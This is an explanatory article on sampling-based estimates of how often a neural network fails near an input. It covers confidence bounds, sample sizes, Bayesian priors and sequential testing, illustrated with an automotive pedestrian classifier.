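# Estimating how often a neural network fails near an input: sampling, confidence bounds and automotive safety evidence

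## What does a sampling-based robustness estimate measure?

Sampling-based robustness estimation tests how well a neural network resists small changes to its input. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to training data rather than rules written by a programmer. The tester takes an input that the network handles correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies, runs the network on each and counts the failures. The share of failures estimates the probability of failure near that input. Researchers became interested in such tests after finding that image classifiers with excellent results on clean pictures can give wrong answers after changes too small for a person to notice. Robustness is important in cars, where a network may be used to tell from camera images whether the object ahead is a person.

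### A pedestrian in noise

Suppose a neural network in a car gives each camera image one label, and it correctly labels a certain photograph "pedestrian". Sensor noise changes the pixel values slightly each time the camera photographs the same street. The tester has to settle four things before asking how often noise changes the network's label.

The input region is the set of images under test. A common choice is every image in which no pixel value differs from a given photograph by more than a fixed amount, often 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each can take 17 levels within this limit, so the region contains about $10^{3780}$ pictures, too many to test them all.

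The input model is the probability distribution from which the tester draws images in that region. Under a uniform model, every image in the region is equally likely, while a Gaussian (bell-curve) model makes small disturbances more likely than large ones. The choice affects the result, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that testers rarely know the true distribution of the noise.

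The rule, or property, is the condition the network must meet. In this example, the label must stay "pedestrian". Rules can also apply to networks whose inputs aren't photographs. The ACAS Xu network, a well-known test case, gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft so that it avoids a second aircraft. Its inputs are positions, headings and speeds, and its rules forbid advice that would lead to a collision.

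The score measures how close an input comes to breaking the rule, and the network breaks the rule when the score reaches zero. For a classifier the score comes from the logits, the raw numbers that the network computes for each label before it turns them into probabilities. With $z_i(x)$ for the logit of label $i$ on image $x$, and $c$ for the correct label, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c}\,\big(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\big).$$

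If the network gives the clean photograph 7.1 for "pedestrian" and 4.0 for "cyclist", the next-highest class, the score is 4.0 − 7.1 = −3.1 and the rule holds. If it gives a noisy copy 5.2 and 5.9, the score is 5.9 − 5.2 = +0.7 and the network misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, combined these ingredients into one number. The violation probability $p$ is the probability that an input drawn from the input model makes the network break the rule. With $q(x)$ for the density of the input model,

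$$p = P_{X \sim q}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big) = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\; q(x)\,dx.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 where the network breaks the rule and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the total probability of the images where the network fails. Under a uniform input model, $p$ is the fraction of the region's volume that these images fill. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, equivalently describes $p$ as the proportion of failures in an endless series of independent draws. Many authors report the complement, $1-p$, as "probabilistic robustness". Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use the same integral and score, and train networks to make $p$ smaller.

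Testers sample because no one can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. The plain Monte Carlo estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of draws. It works poorly when failures are so rare that random sampling is unlikely to produce one, and Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting for that case.

A violation probability depends on the network, the region and the input model, so it is meaningless if the region and input model aren't stated. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, tested a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Averaged over the test pictures that the network labels correctly without noise, the failure rate was 2.4% under uniform noise of up to 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 steps in 255). It rose to 24%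 at 0.08 and 53% at 0.12.

### Proof and attack

Formal verification is the older and stricter approach. The goal is to prove mathematically that the rule holds for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample. In practice, a tool may also fail to reach an answer. In the 2026 edition of the annual competition for verification tools, a tool received 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A sound method never reports that the rule holds when it does not, and the large penalty reflects how much weight the field places on this property.

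Better engineering cannot entirely remove the computational difficulty of proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron. A tool that must always reach a definite answer therefore splits the problem into cases, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially. Sound methods that need less computation calculate a guaranteed range for the output and return "unknown" when the range is too wide to settle the matter. The practical limit is often the memory of the graphics processor. In one of their tests, bounding a network with a single, very wide hidden layer took about 27 gigabytes.

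Verifiers have improved a lot since Webb and colleagues wrote that exact methods did not scale to common image classifiers. The 2026 competition included benchmarks for vision transformers and for VGG-16, a large, older image network, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof on a large ResNet. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Formal verification checks whether any bad input exists, which is nearly the same as checking whether the integral $p$ is exactly zero. If no bad input exists, $p$ is zero, but $p$ can also be zero when the bad inputs form a set so thin that it has no volume, which random draws would never hit. This exception matters little for ordinary networks. Their scores vary continuously, so an input with a score above zero has neighbours that also score above zero, and together they have some volume. That volume may be extremely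 small, however. A counterexample alone does not tell a tester whether $p$ is $10^{-30}$ or 0.3, which was Webb and colleagues' main complaint about the yes-or-no question.

With sampling, by contrast, a single failure disproves the rule as firmly as any verifier could, because the tester can rerun the network on that image and see it fail. But however many sampled images pass, another image covered by the rule could still fail.

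In an adversarial attack, the attacker instead searches for one bad input, usually by following the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand that search. The ResNet-18 that kept 97.64% of its labels under uniform noise in PRBench kept 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, for changes of about the same size. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own ResNet-18, where noise of up to 8 steps left 99.30% of correct labels intact and a gradient attack of ten iterations within the same limits left 6.33%.

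A simple linear example helps explain these figures. Suppose a score is linear in an image's $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values, with weights of equal size, and each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker can push every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel. The attack therefore moves the score $\sqrt{3d} = 96$ times as far as one standard deviation of uniform noise. If an image's score lies ten of these standard deviations below the failure threshold of zero, the attack easily causes a failure, yet the violation probability under noise is less than $10^{-23}$. Real networks are not linear, but the same effect carries over well enough to explain how a network can be nearly immune to noise and still defenceless against an attacker.

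A low $p$ is not evidence that a network resists attack. In PRBench, a network trained on noisy pictures kept 99.12% of its labels under noise but almost none under the strongest attacks. A network trained on attacked pictures did better on both, keeping 99.63% of its labels under noise and reaching 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.85% to 83.83%.

Randomized smoothing also draws random noise, but uses it to build a new classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a classifier that returns the label the original network gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The method then certifies, with a chosen level of confidence, a radius within which no disturbance can change the new classifier's label. The violation probability describes the original network, and only under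 random disturbances.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

Test results usually take a form like "$p$ is below 0.001 with 95% confidence", which contains two probabilities that readers often confuse.

The 0.001 describes the network together with the input model, and means that fewer than one noisy copy in a thousand loses the label. The 95% describes the testing procedure. The tester uses the samples to compute an upper confidence bound, a value that lies above the true $p$ in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of repeated experiments. This share is the confidence level, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The true $p$ is fixed, but the bound varies because each experiment draws different noise.

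In the simplest case, the tester draws 3,000 noisy copies of the photograph and signs the sentence only if the network fails on none of them. A network with $p$ of exactly 0.001 would pass with probability $0.999^{3000}$, just under 5%. A worse network passes less often; at $p = 0.002$ the chance is about 0.25%. So for any network with $p$ of 0.001 or more, fewer than 5 in 100 repeated tests would end in a signature.

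A signed sentence does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being true. If a supplier submits 1,000 networks, all with $p = 0.002$, two or three will pass by chance. Every signed sentence for those networks will be false, even though the procedure worked exactly as specified. The proportion of signed sentences that are true depends on which networks people submit, and the confidence level does not account for that.

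*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the error to confusing what a researcher knows before seeing the data with what the researcher knows afterwards. Before the test, the procedure has a fixed chance of producing a correct bound, but once the bound has been computed, it is either correct or not. Calculating the probability that this particular network's $p$ lies below 0.001 requires a further assumption, a prior distribution over the possible values of $p$. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same point and adds that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. In the camera test, the draws must at least be independent and come from the stated input model.

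Training in statistics gives little protection against these misreadings. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found them among students, clinicians, researchers and statisticians. In one study, Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval. All six were false, and about 2% of the participants rejected them all. The engineers and managers who read a safety report probably do no better.

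The sentence also has limits unrelated to confidence. It covers one photograph, and a different pedestrian in different light would need a separate test. It doesn't rule out bad images either, because the region contains $10^{3780}$ small pictures, and under a uniform input model with $p$ just under 0.001, the network could misclassify nearly $10^{3777}$ of them. A failure rate of 0.001 is not obviously small. If a camera filmed this one scene at 30 frames a second, with fresh noise in every frame, the network would mislabel a frame about once every 33 seconds. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes more samples but doesn't make the pedestrian safer, because the network is unchanged.

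An estimate of $p$ alone is weaker evidence than a confidence bound. Three failures in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 0.0003, but another 10,000 draws will probably give a different one. Cohen and colleagues considered using the estimator of Webb and colleagues but decided against it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. Their objection applies to the method of estimating $p$, not to its definition.

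### Why settle for a probability?

A network that classifies objects in a car's path will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, and even if it were, it would probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. Webb and colleagues used this example to argue that, because most applications tolerate some risk, it can be enough to show that $p$ lies below a threshold. This threshold, the critical probability, is the largest violation probability that the assessor will accept, and it is fixed before the test. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems for regulators, presents this kind of check as the way around the limits of formal methods. The check needs no access to the network's internals and works on very large models, but its reliability depends on how the tester samples.

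The argument from size is somewhat weaker now that verifiers have improved, but the argument from imperfection is as strong as before. If an attack succeeds on essentially every test picture, as it did on the ordinary ResNet-18, even a perfect verifier with unlimited time would return "violated" for all those pictures. These results would be correct but of little use to an engineer choosing between two networks.

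Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, reached a similar view from software engineering. They noted that inputs close to a given one are not all equally likely, and that in a non-adversarial setting a failure on a very improbable input may be acceptable. Their definition, however, covers the whole input space rather than the surroundings of one input. It requires the outputs to be close for most pairs of nearby inputs, with pairs weighted by how likely they are to occur.

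All of this assumes that inputs are drawn at random. When an attacker chooses the input, $p$ is the wrong measure. Webb and colleagues note that, with an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest bad input may matter more than how common bad inputs are. An attacker can be modelled as an input distribution that puts all its weight on a single bad image, for which $p$ equals 1. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the worst case over all distributions on the region is exactly adversarial robustness. Zhao accordingly relates attack results to a system's security and violation probabilities to its safety, and warns that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, not of the network alone.

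Two automotive industry terms describe where such evidence has to fit. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated driving system is designed to work. A test around one photograph examines a single point in that domain. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault, as when a camera and its network both work as built but the network mistakes a pedestrian for something else.

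## How many samples does a claim need?

A tester who draws 3,000 noisy copies of the pedestrian photograph and sees no failure can claim that $p$ is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. A short calculation gives this figure of 3,000 and the number of samples needed for stronger claims. That number depends much more on how small a $p$ the tester wants to claim than on the confidence level.

### When nothing fails

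Each draw from the input model makes the network break the rule with probability $p$, so it passes with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The tester therefore looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean test has probability exactly $\alpha$, and uses it as the upper confidence bound $p_U$:

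$$(1-p_U)^n = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U = 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

This bound is wrong only if the true $p$ is larger than $p_U$, and in that case the probability of a test with no failures was less than $\alpha$. For large $n$, the bound is close to $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$. At 95% confidence, $\ln 20$ is 2.996, so the upper bound after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, which is known as the "rule of three".

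Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out only a complication rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to repeated training runs of a model, counting each run as one trial, so it takes 59 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5%.

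To plan a test, the tester turns the formula around. Showing that $p$ is below a critical probability $p_0$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p_0}$$

draws, all of them clean. These are the resulting counts:

| Critical probability | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |
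| $10^{-6}$ | 3.00 million | 4.61 million | 13.8 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3.00 billion | 4.61 billion | 13.8 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% cuts the accepted chance of a wrong bound, $\alpha$, from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million, but it takes only 4.6 times as many samples, because $n$ grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Lowering the critical probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe the same problem with rare failures in ordinary software, where a failure that affects one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to appear even once. Raising the confidence level is therefore the easiest way to make a test report look stronger, so a reader should look at the bound on $p$ first.

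A test that finds no failures provides very little information if the number of samples is small compared with $1/p$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.001 or 0.0005, and 520 prompts produce no harm. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps to distinguish them. If the rates are instead 0.01 and 0.005, the same result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, because at these rates the tester would expect some failures in 520 prompts.

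*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a test with no failures also gives no lower bound on $p$ other than zero. This doesn't matter to a tester who wants to show that a network is good enough, but showing that a network is too bad to use requires observing failures.

### When a few draws fail

Suppose the network fails on $k$ of the $n$ draws. The tester asks the same question as before, with "at most $k$ failures" in place of "no failures". The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which so few failures would have probability $\alpha$:

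$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

This is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) provides charts for reading off such limits and planning sample sizes. With $k=0$ the sum has one term and the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. For other values of $k$, a computer solves the equation quickly.

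When $p$ is small, the required number of draws is about a constant divided by the critical probability. *Exponential life distribution (or HPP model) tests*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, lists these constants for testing factory equipment, and they apply equally to rare failures of a network. At 95% confidence the constant is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. Showing that $p$ is below 0.001 takes 4,742 draws if one failure is allowed, compared with 2,995 if none is. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact bound to control policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), with each simulated run as one trial. By the formula above, showing the looser claim that fewer than 5% of runs fail, at 90% confidence, takes 45 runs with no failure, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

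A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it often rejects good networks. A network with $p = 0.0005$, half the critical probability of 0.001, gets through 2,995 draws without a failure only 22% of the time. It passes 31% of the time if the plan allows one failure in 4,742 draws, and 77% of the time if the plan allows ten failures in about 17,000 draws. A network with $p$ of exactly 0.001 passes each of these tests 5% of the time. For this reason, NIST recommends raising the number of allowed failures until the test becomes impractically long.

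*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their true confidence never falls below the stated level. But failures come in whole numbers, so the true confidence of a 95% interval is usually somewhat above 95%, which makes the interval a little wider than necessary.

The usual textbook alternative, the observed failure share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is much worse here. It assumes that the observed share is approximately normally distributed. After a test with no failures, the share and its standard error are both zero, so the interval is just the point zero. If $p$ is $10^{-6}$ and the tester draws a million inputs, 37% of such tests have no failures, and the "95% interval" misses the true value in all of them. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns more generally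 that for rare events this approximation can fall well short of its stated confidence even with very large samples.

A smaller mistake is to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval after seeing the data. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit after a test with no failures is about $3.69/n$ instead of $3/n$. In 2004, StatPages' online calculator *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* gained a special treatment that switched from the two-sided to the one-sided interval when the count was zero. This was removed in 2007 because, for some values of $p$, the intervals contained $p$ less than 95% of the time.

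### Measuring p instead of bounding it

An engineer comparing two networks may want the value of $p$ itself, and this is far more expensive. A common tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average $\hat p$ of $n$ independent quantities between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

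Estimating $p$ to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.84 million draws by this formula, while showing that $p$ is below 0.001 takes only 2,995 draws without a failure. The estimate is more informative because it bounds $p$ on both sides, but even the one-sided version, $p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, needs 1.5 million draws without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 0.001, 500 times as many as the zero-failure rule. The bounds also differ in small tests. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a paper on simplified models of brain circuits, calculates that with 32 draws the one-sided Hoeffding bound adds 0.216 to the observed average. The exact bound for 32 draws without a failure is about 0.09.

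Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it has to hold for every possible $p$, including 0.5, where results vary most. A single draw has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and only about 0.03 when $p$ is 0.001, but the formula gives the same sample size for both.

A fixed margin is useless for rare events. If $p$ is $10^{-6}$, an estimate accurate to within 0.001 is too coarse to distinguish this network from one that fails a hundred times as often, or from one that never fails. The margin has to shrink along with $p$, and the number of draws grows as the inverse square of the margin. A margin of $10^{-6}$ takes 1.84 trillion draws by Hoeffding's formula.

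Chernoff bounds do better because they take account of the fact that rare events scatter less. In the form that Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true value by $\eta$ or more is at most

$$P(\hat p \le p-\eta) \le e^{-n\eta^2/(2p)}.$$

A clean test gives an estimate of zero, which is $p$ too low, so $\eta = p$ and the right-hand side becomes $e^{-np/2}$. Setting this to 5% gives $n = 5{,}991$ for $p = 0.001$, only twice the exact count. But the right-hand side depends on $p$, which the tester doesn't know.

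The advantage disappears if the tester replaces $p$ with its largest possible value, 1. Baluta and colleagues calculate that a direct estimate of this kind needs over 55 million samples, with their error parameter set to 0.001 and 99% confidence. At 70.9 milliseconds per image, a published figure for a 152-layer network, that is more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for one photograph. Their formula gives a larger number than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with about 9.2 million samples. They still had good reason to drop estimation and build a tool that only decides whether $p$ lies below a threshold.

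*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) handles the unknown $p$ differently, by updating a confidence interval for it as results come in. The weights of a Bayesian neural network are random, and each trial draws one set of weights and formally verifies the resulting network, so every sample takes a lot of computation. The paper describes the Chernoff sample size as often overly conservative. Its algorithm puts the current interval into a tighter formula by Massart, which can reduce the number of trials still required. Loose inequalities are still common in this field. Six of the fifteen studies in a table by Zhao rely on a Hoeffding or Chernoff inequality.

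For rare events, the sensible measure of accuracy is relative error, the size of the error compared with $p$. The standard error of the plain Monte Carlo estimate, divided by $p$, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about $100/p$ draws. This is 100,000 draws if $p$ is 0.001 and 100 billion if it is $10^{-9}$. Getting within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence requires about 384 failures. For small $p$, even an estimate with a 10% standard error takes about 33 times as many draws as ruling out, at 95% confidence, values larger than $p$.

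The draws are uninformative because nearly all of them fall where no failure can occur. Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a small safety monitor whose fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the inputs in use, or about one draw in 176. Their tool first proves that the program is correct for all other inputs, then samples only from the remaining region. On programs with rare failures concentrated in one place, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. The approach depends on dividing the input space along the branches in the program's code, and an image classifier has no branches suited to this.

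### Ten thousand clean copies

Suppose the tester draws 10,000 noisy copies of the pedestrian photograph from a uniform input model and the network labels every one "pedestrian". The exact upper bound at 95% confidence is

$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/10000} = 0.0002995,$$

and the rule of three gives 0.0003. The tester may claim that fewer than 3 in 10,000 noisy copies of this photograph lose the label. With the same images and 99.9999% confidence, the bound is 0.00138. If one copy had failed, the 95% bound would have been 0.00047.

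The 10,000 clean copies are not enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. *CC-Cert* (2021), which certifies image classifiers against changes such as rotation and brightness, compares its method with this kind of counting. It gives the clean-test bound as a constant over $n$ and concludes that a bound of $10^{-4}$ takes at least 10,000 transformed copies. The constant is $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about 3 at 95% confidence, so the tester needs about 30,000.

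Suppose the target is $10^{-9}$ and the computer processes 10,000 images a second, which is plausible for a small network on one graphics processor. Testing the 3 billion copies needed for 95% confidence takes about three and a half days, and reaching 99.9999% confidence takes 16 days. A network as slow as the one in Baluta and colleagues' example would need 6.7 years for the 95% claim. Brute-force testing is therefore feasible for a single photograph and a fast network, but testing a thousand photographs separately at 95% confidence would keep the same processor busy for nine and a half years. These tests also estimate a probability per image, whereas a road-safety target is normally a failure rate per hour of driving.

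### The Bayesian bound

A tester who wants to state the probability that this network's $p$ is below some value needs a prior distribution. The simplest is uniform, with every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, here $(1-p)^n$, and rescales the result so that the total is 1. After $n$ clean draws the posterior density is

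$$f(p \mid \text{no failure}) = (n+1)(1-p)^n,$$

which is the Beta$(1, n+1)$ distribution. The posterior probability that $p$ exceeds a value $x$ is $(1-x)^{n+1}$, and setting it to $\alpha$ gives the bound $1-\alpha^{1/(n+1)}$, or about $3/(n+1)$ at 95%.

This is the zero-failure rule with one extra clean draw. A similar match holds after failures. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian bound for $k$ failures in $n$ draws equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for $k$ failures in $n+1$ draws. This follows from an identity between the binomial and Beta distributions, which Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use in *Robustness Margin* to put confidence limits on how robust a network is across many images. For the 10,000 clean copies, the Bayesian and Clopper-Pearson bounds differ by about 0.00000003.

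The numbers agree, but they mean different things. The Bayesian tester can say that, given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below 0.0003. Most readers of a safety report assume it is making this kind of claim. The claim is only as good as the prior, and a uniform prior is an odd description of what anyone believes about a network that already works, because it assigns a probability of one half to the network failing on most noisy copies.

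Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the uniform prior and other priors that statisticians usually regard as uninformative give very different bounds when nothing has failed. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. With a uniform prior, the 95% bound on the risk is 1.8%. Other symmetric priors, which put more weight near 0 and 1, can make the bound arbitrarily close to zero. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure gives a bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value. A car maker could justify an informative prior in the same way from a good record on earlier networks, and an assessor would reasonably ask who chose the prior and whether the new network is similar to the old ones.

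Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper bound is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while using the average of a carefully chosen posterior gave 5.3%. The upper bound made the disorder look less likely because a positive result is weaker evidence of illness when false positives are more common. An upper bound on $p$ is cautious only in calculations where a larger $p$ makes the outcome worse.

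### What the formulas assume

Multiplying $1-p$ by itself $n$ times is valid because the draws are independent. If the 10,000 copies were 100 different noise patterns, each repeated 100 times with changes too small to matter, the test would give little more information than 100 independent draws, and the correct bound would be about 0.03 instead of 0.0003. The network must not carry anything over from one trial to the next. Baluta and colleagues make this an explicit condition, and *CORE-RL* meets it by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. An ordinary image classifier satisfies the condition automatically, but a tracker that uses information stored from earlier frames does not. The draws must also come from the stated input model, since the bound applies only to that model's $p$.

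The network has to stay fixed so that there is a single $p$ to bound. If a developer retrains the network after a failure, the earlier failure-free samples came from a different network and no longer count. Testing the repaired network on the same images doesn't solve this, because the developer may have adjusted it to those images. *ApproxBrain* therefore keeps a separate set of test runs for certification and never uses it when searching for a good model.

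Trying many networks and reporting the winner causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with $p$ of exactly 0.001, and tests each on 2,995 fresh draws. The chance that at least one version passes is 64%. The developer can fix this by dividing $\alpha$ by 20, which only doubles the count to about 6,000 draws per version.

The tester also has to fix $n$ in advance to keep the promised $\alpha$. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 draws, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742 to try to meet the one-failure criterion. Each criterion on its own would accept a network with $p = 0.001$ at most 5% of the time, but this procedure would accept it 7.6% of the time. Ray and Thakkar note that Hoeffding's bound is also valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand. A tester who wants to look at results as they arrive and decide whether to stop or continue needs a test designed for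 that purpose.

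## When may testing stop early?

A test with a fixed number of draws often wastes effort. If a network fails on five of its first 20 noisy copies of the input, its violation probability is clearly not below 0.001, and the other 2,975 draws add nothing. If it fails only once, at draw 2,900, the tester has used nearly all the draws and still can't claim that the probability is below 0.001. Deciding during the test to stop, continue or start again because of such results changes the chance of a wrong result.

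### Trying until the test passes

Suppose the pedestrian network has a $p$ of exactly 0.001, the critical probability, and passes if it gets through 2,995 draws without a failure. One attempt succeeds 5% of the time, as the 95% confidence level allows. A team that may draw fresh noise and try again, up to 14 attempts in all, succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

The team then submits 2,995 genuine, failure-free draws and claims 95% confidence, but its procedure passes this network about half the time.

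Retrying takes little time. An attempt ends at its first failure, after 950 draws on average, so 14 attempts use about 13,000 images, which takes little more than a second on a computer that processes 10,000 images a second. An engineer can also begin a second attempt without intending to deceive anyone, by seeing a failure, blaming the image loader and restarting the script. Retrying helps clearly worse networks less. With $p = 0.002$, at least one of 14 attempts succeeds only 3.4% of the time.

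Extending a test after a failure also raises the pass rate, but more slowly. At $p = 0.001$, one extension, to the one-failure target, raises it from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions, to about 6,300 draws with two failures and about 7,750 with three, raise it to 9.4% and 10.8%. A tester who keeps extending indefinitely is certain to pass the network, because the observed failure rate will eventually fall, by chance, any chosen number of standard errors below the true rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in website experiments, where companies monitor results continuously with methods that assume a fixed sample, and so get many more false positives than they think.

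Dividing $\alpha$ by 14, as for a developer with several versions of a network, is valid, but it raises the number of clean draws needed per attempt to 5,632. It also discards every draw from the failed attempts, whereas a sequential test keeps them.

### The sequential probability ratio test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard method. The tester first chooses a critical probability $p_0$, here $10^{-3}$, and a lower value $p_1$, here $10^{-4}$, at which the network is good enough that rejecting it would be a mistake. The tester also chooses $\alpha$, the accepted chance of passing a network with $p = p_0$, and $\beta$, the accepted chance of rejecting one with $p = p_1$. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1%.

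After $n$ draws with $k$ failures, the tester computes how many times as likely these results are under $p_1$ as under $p_0$:

$$\Lambda_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The ratio $\Lambda_n$ starts at 1. Each clean draw multiplies it by 1.0009, and each failure divides it by ten. The tester accepts the network as soon as $\Lambda_n \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha = 99$, rejects it as soon as $\Lambda_n \le \beta/(1-\alpha) = 1/99$, and otherwise draws another image.

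The upper boundary limits the probability of acceptance under $p_0$ to 1/99, or about 1%. This is because every series of results that ends in acceptance is at least 99 times as likely under $p_1$ as under $p_0$, and together these series have a probability of at most 1 under $p_1$. The same reasoning, with the roles exchanged, applies to the lower boundary.

With no failures, the number of draws needed to reach 99 is

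$$n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(0.9999/0.999)} = \frac{4.595}{0.0009005} \approx 5{,}103.$$

A failure takes away $\ln 10 = 2.303$ from the logarithm of the ratio, and the tester needs about 2,557 more clean draws to win it back. The whole test fits in a small table:

| Failures so far | Accept at draw | Reject if the latest failure came by draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,103 | – |
| 1 | 7,661 | – |
| 2 | 10,219 | 13 |
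| 3 | 12,777 | 2,571 |
| 4 | 15,335 | 5,129 |

A network with $p = 10^{-4}$ has a 60% chance of no failures in the first 5,103 draws, and the sequential test takes about 6,800 draws on average. For a network with $p = 10^{-3}$, the average is about 3,900. A fixed plan with the same two error rates needs about 11,600 draws for either network and allows up to four failures.

The saving is smaller for networks whose failure probability $p$ lies between the two values, a range that *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) calls the indifference region. At $p = 0.0004$ the test takes more than 10,000 draws on average, and it does not guarantee either verdict, because the tester has declared in advance that either is acceptable.

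One of the actual error rates can also slightly exceed its target, although the two never add up to more than $\alpha+\beta$. In this example, the chance of passing a bad network could be 1.01% instead of 1%. But actual rates are often lower than planned. Legay and Delahaye report a simulated test with targets of 20% and 10% in which the observed rates were 17.5% and 8.2%.

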